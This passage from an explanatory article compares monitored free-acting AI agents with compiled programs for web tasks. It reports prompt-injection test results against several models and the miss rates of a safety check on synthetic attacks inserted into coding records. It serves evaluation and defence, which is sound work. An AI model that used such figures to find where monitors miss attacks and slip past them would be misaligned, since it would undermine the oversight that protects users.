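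Anthropic's evidence on safety is stronger than Piet and colleagues' argument might suggest. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on, and 0.09% succeeded on average with all permission checks off, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. The result depends heavily on the model, since 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable automatic-review mode.

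The attacks had been prepared against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often. In a separate test on coding tasks, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real work. Anthropic's check missed 12% of these at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic chose these attacks to be harder than real traffic, but a compiled program would keep its steps unchanged without needing to recognise them.

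The main argument for monitored agents is that they are more useful. They can attempt tasks on sites nobody has built an interface for, and they don't stop every time a city adds a question to a form. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, although those who chose to switch may already have been more productive. However, Anthropic's safety advice for Chrome is to start with trusted sites and avoid unfamiliar ones or those with content from unknown users. Anyone who followed it strictly would lose much of the advantage of a free-acting agent.

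Anthropic's experiment compared automatic checks with human approval, and neither company has published a comparison with compiled programs. The two sides also disagree less than the word "default" suggests. Piet and colleagues accept a restricted free-acting agent when a program fails, and Anthropic still advises people to review actions that involve money or messages sent in their name. For the parking permit, both approaches let Nadia check the completed form, but the two sides disagree about whether a free-acting agent should fill it in.
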